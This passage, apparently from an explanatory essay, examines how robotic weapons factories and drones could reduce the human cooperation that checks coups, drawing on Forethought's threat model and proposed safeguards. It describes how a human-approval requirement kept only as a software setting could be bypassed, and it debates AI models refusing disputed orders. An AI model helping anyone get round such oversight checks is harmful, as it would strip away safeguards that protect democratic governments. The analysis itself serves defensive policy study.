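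Factory workers are unlikely to stop a coup by refusing to work, because they usually don't know who will receive the drones they build. A soldier ordered to attack parliament can see what is happening and refuse. But factory workers may notice an unexplained order, a missing serial number or lorries leaving at night, so replacing them with machines makes secrecy easier even if it removes little deliberate resistance.

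The need for human cooperation gives people only limited protection against seizures of power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, when armies and factories still depended on people. The protection has been strongest in stable democracies, so they have the most to lose from automation.

Today's robotic factories fall far short of what a secret army would require. At the reported speed, making 10,000 LUCAS airframes in a year would take roughly 55 to 140 robotic cells. The drones would also need engines, electronics and explosives, most of them from other companies. Those suppliers would notice such orders, and the electricity provider might notice the power use.

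This objection may weaken, because at about three workers per cell, as Machina plans for its large factory, those 10,000 airframes would need only about 165 to 420 people. Davidson and colleagues also assume AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can replace manual workers, which might remove some bottlenecks. But even very capable software can't make explosives without raw materials, and a company that builds its own mines and chemical plants becomes harder to hide.

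Rifles can't be used to take over a country without people to fire them. Similarly, if one operator can manage ten drones, someone who wants to use 10,000 at once needs 1,000 operators, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Requiring a person to approve each strike therefore protects against coups as well as mistakes, as long as many different people give the approvals.

That protection is weak if it is only a software setting, as it may be on weapons kept semi-autonomous by policy alone. Anyone who could change the setting on all 10,000 drones would no longer need the operators. And if one loyal officer could approve a whole list of strikes with a single click, whoever ordered them would have to persuade almost nobody, even with a human still in the loop.

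Officials can control a weapons factory without watching its robots by requiring several people to authorise a production order, counting the weapons that leave, and sending them to units under different commanders. Forethought recommends similar measures for military AI, including government oversight of weapons development, several independent AI suppliers, and a command structure in which no one person controls enough systems to stage a coup.

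It also calls for AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup. That conflicts with the Pentagon's wish for models that allow every lawful use, at least when lawyers disagree about what is lawful. In a constitutional crisis, a model that refuses a disputed order might protect democracy or disable a legitimate government's army.

A head of state might remove these checks before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that removing an established safeguard is harder than never adopting it, and that the removal may alert other officials in time to stop the coup. Checks on weapons orders are also fairly cheap. A legislature could require two officials from different departments to approve any large order from an automated weapons factory, and have an outside inspector compare the explosives the factory received with the weapons it produced.
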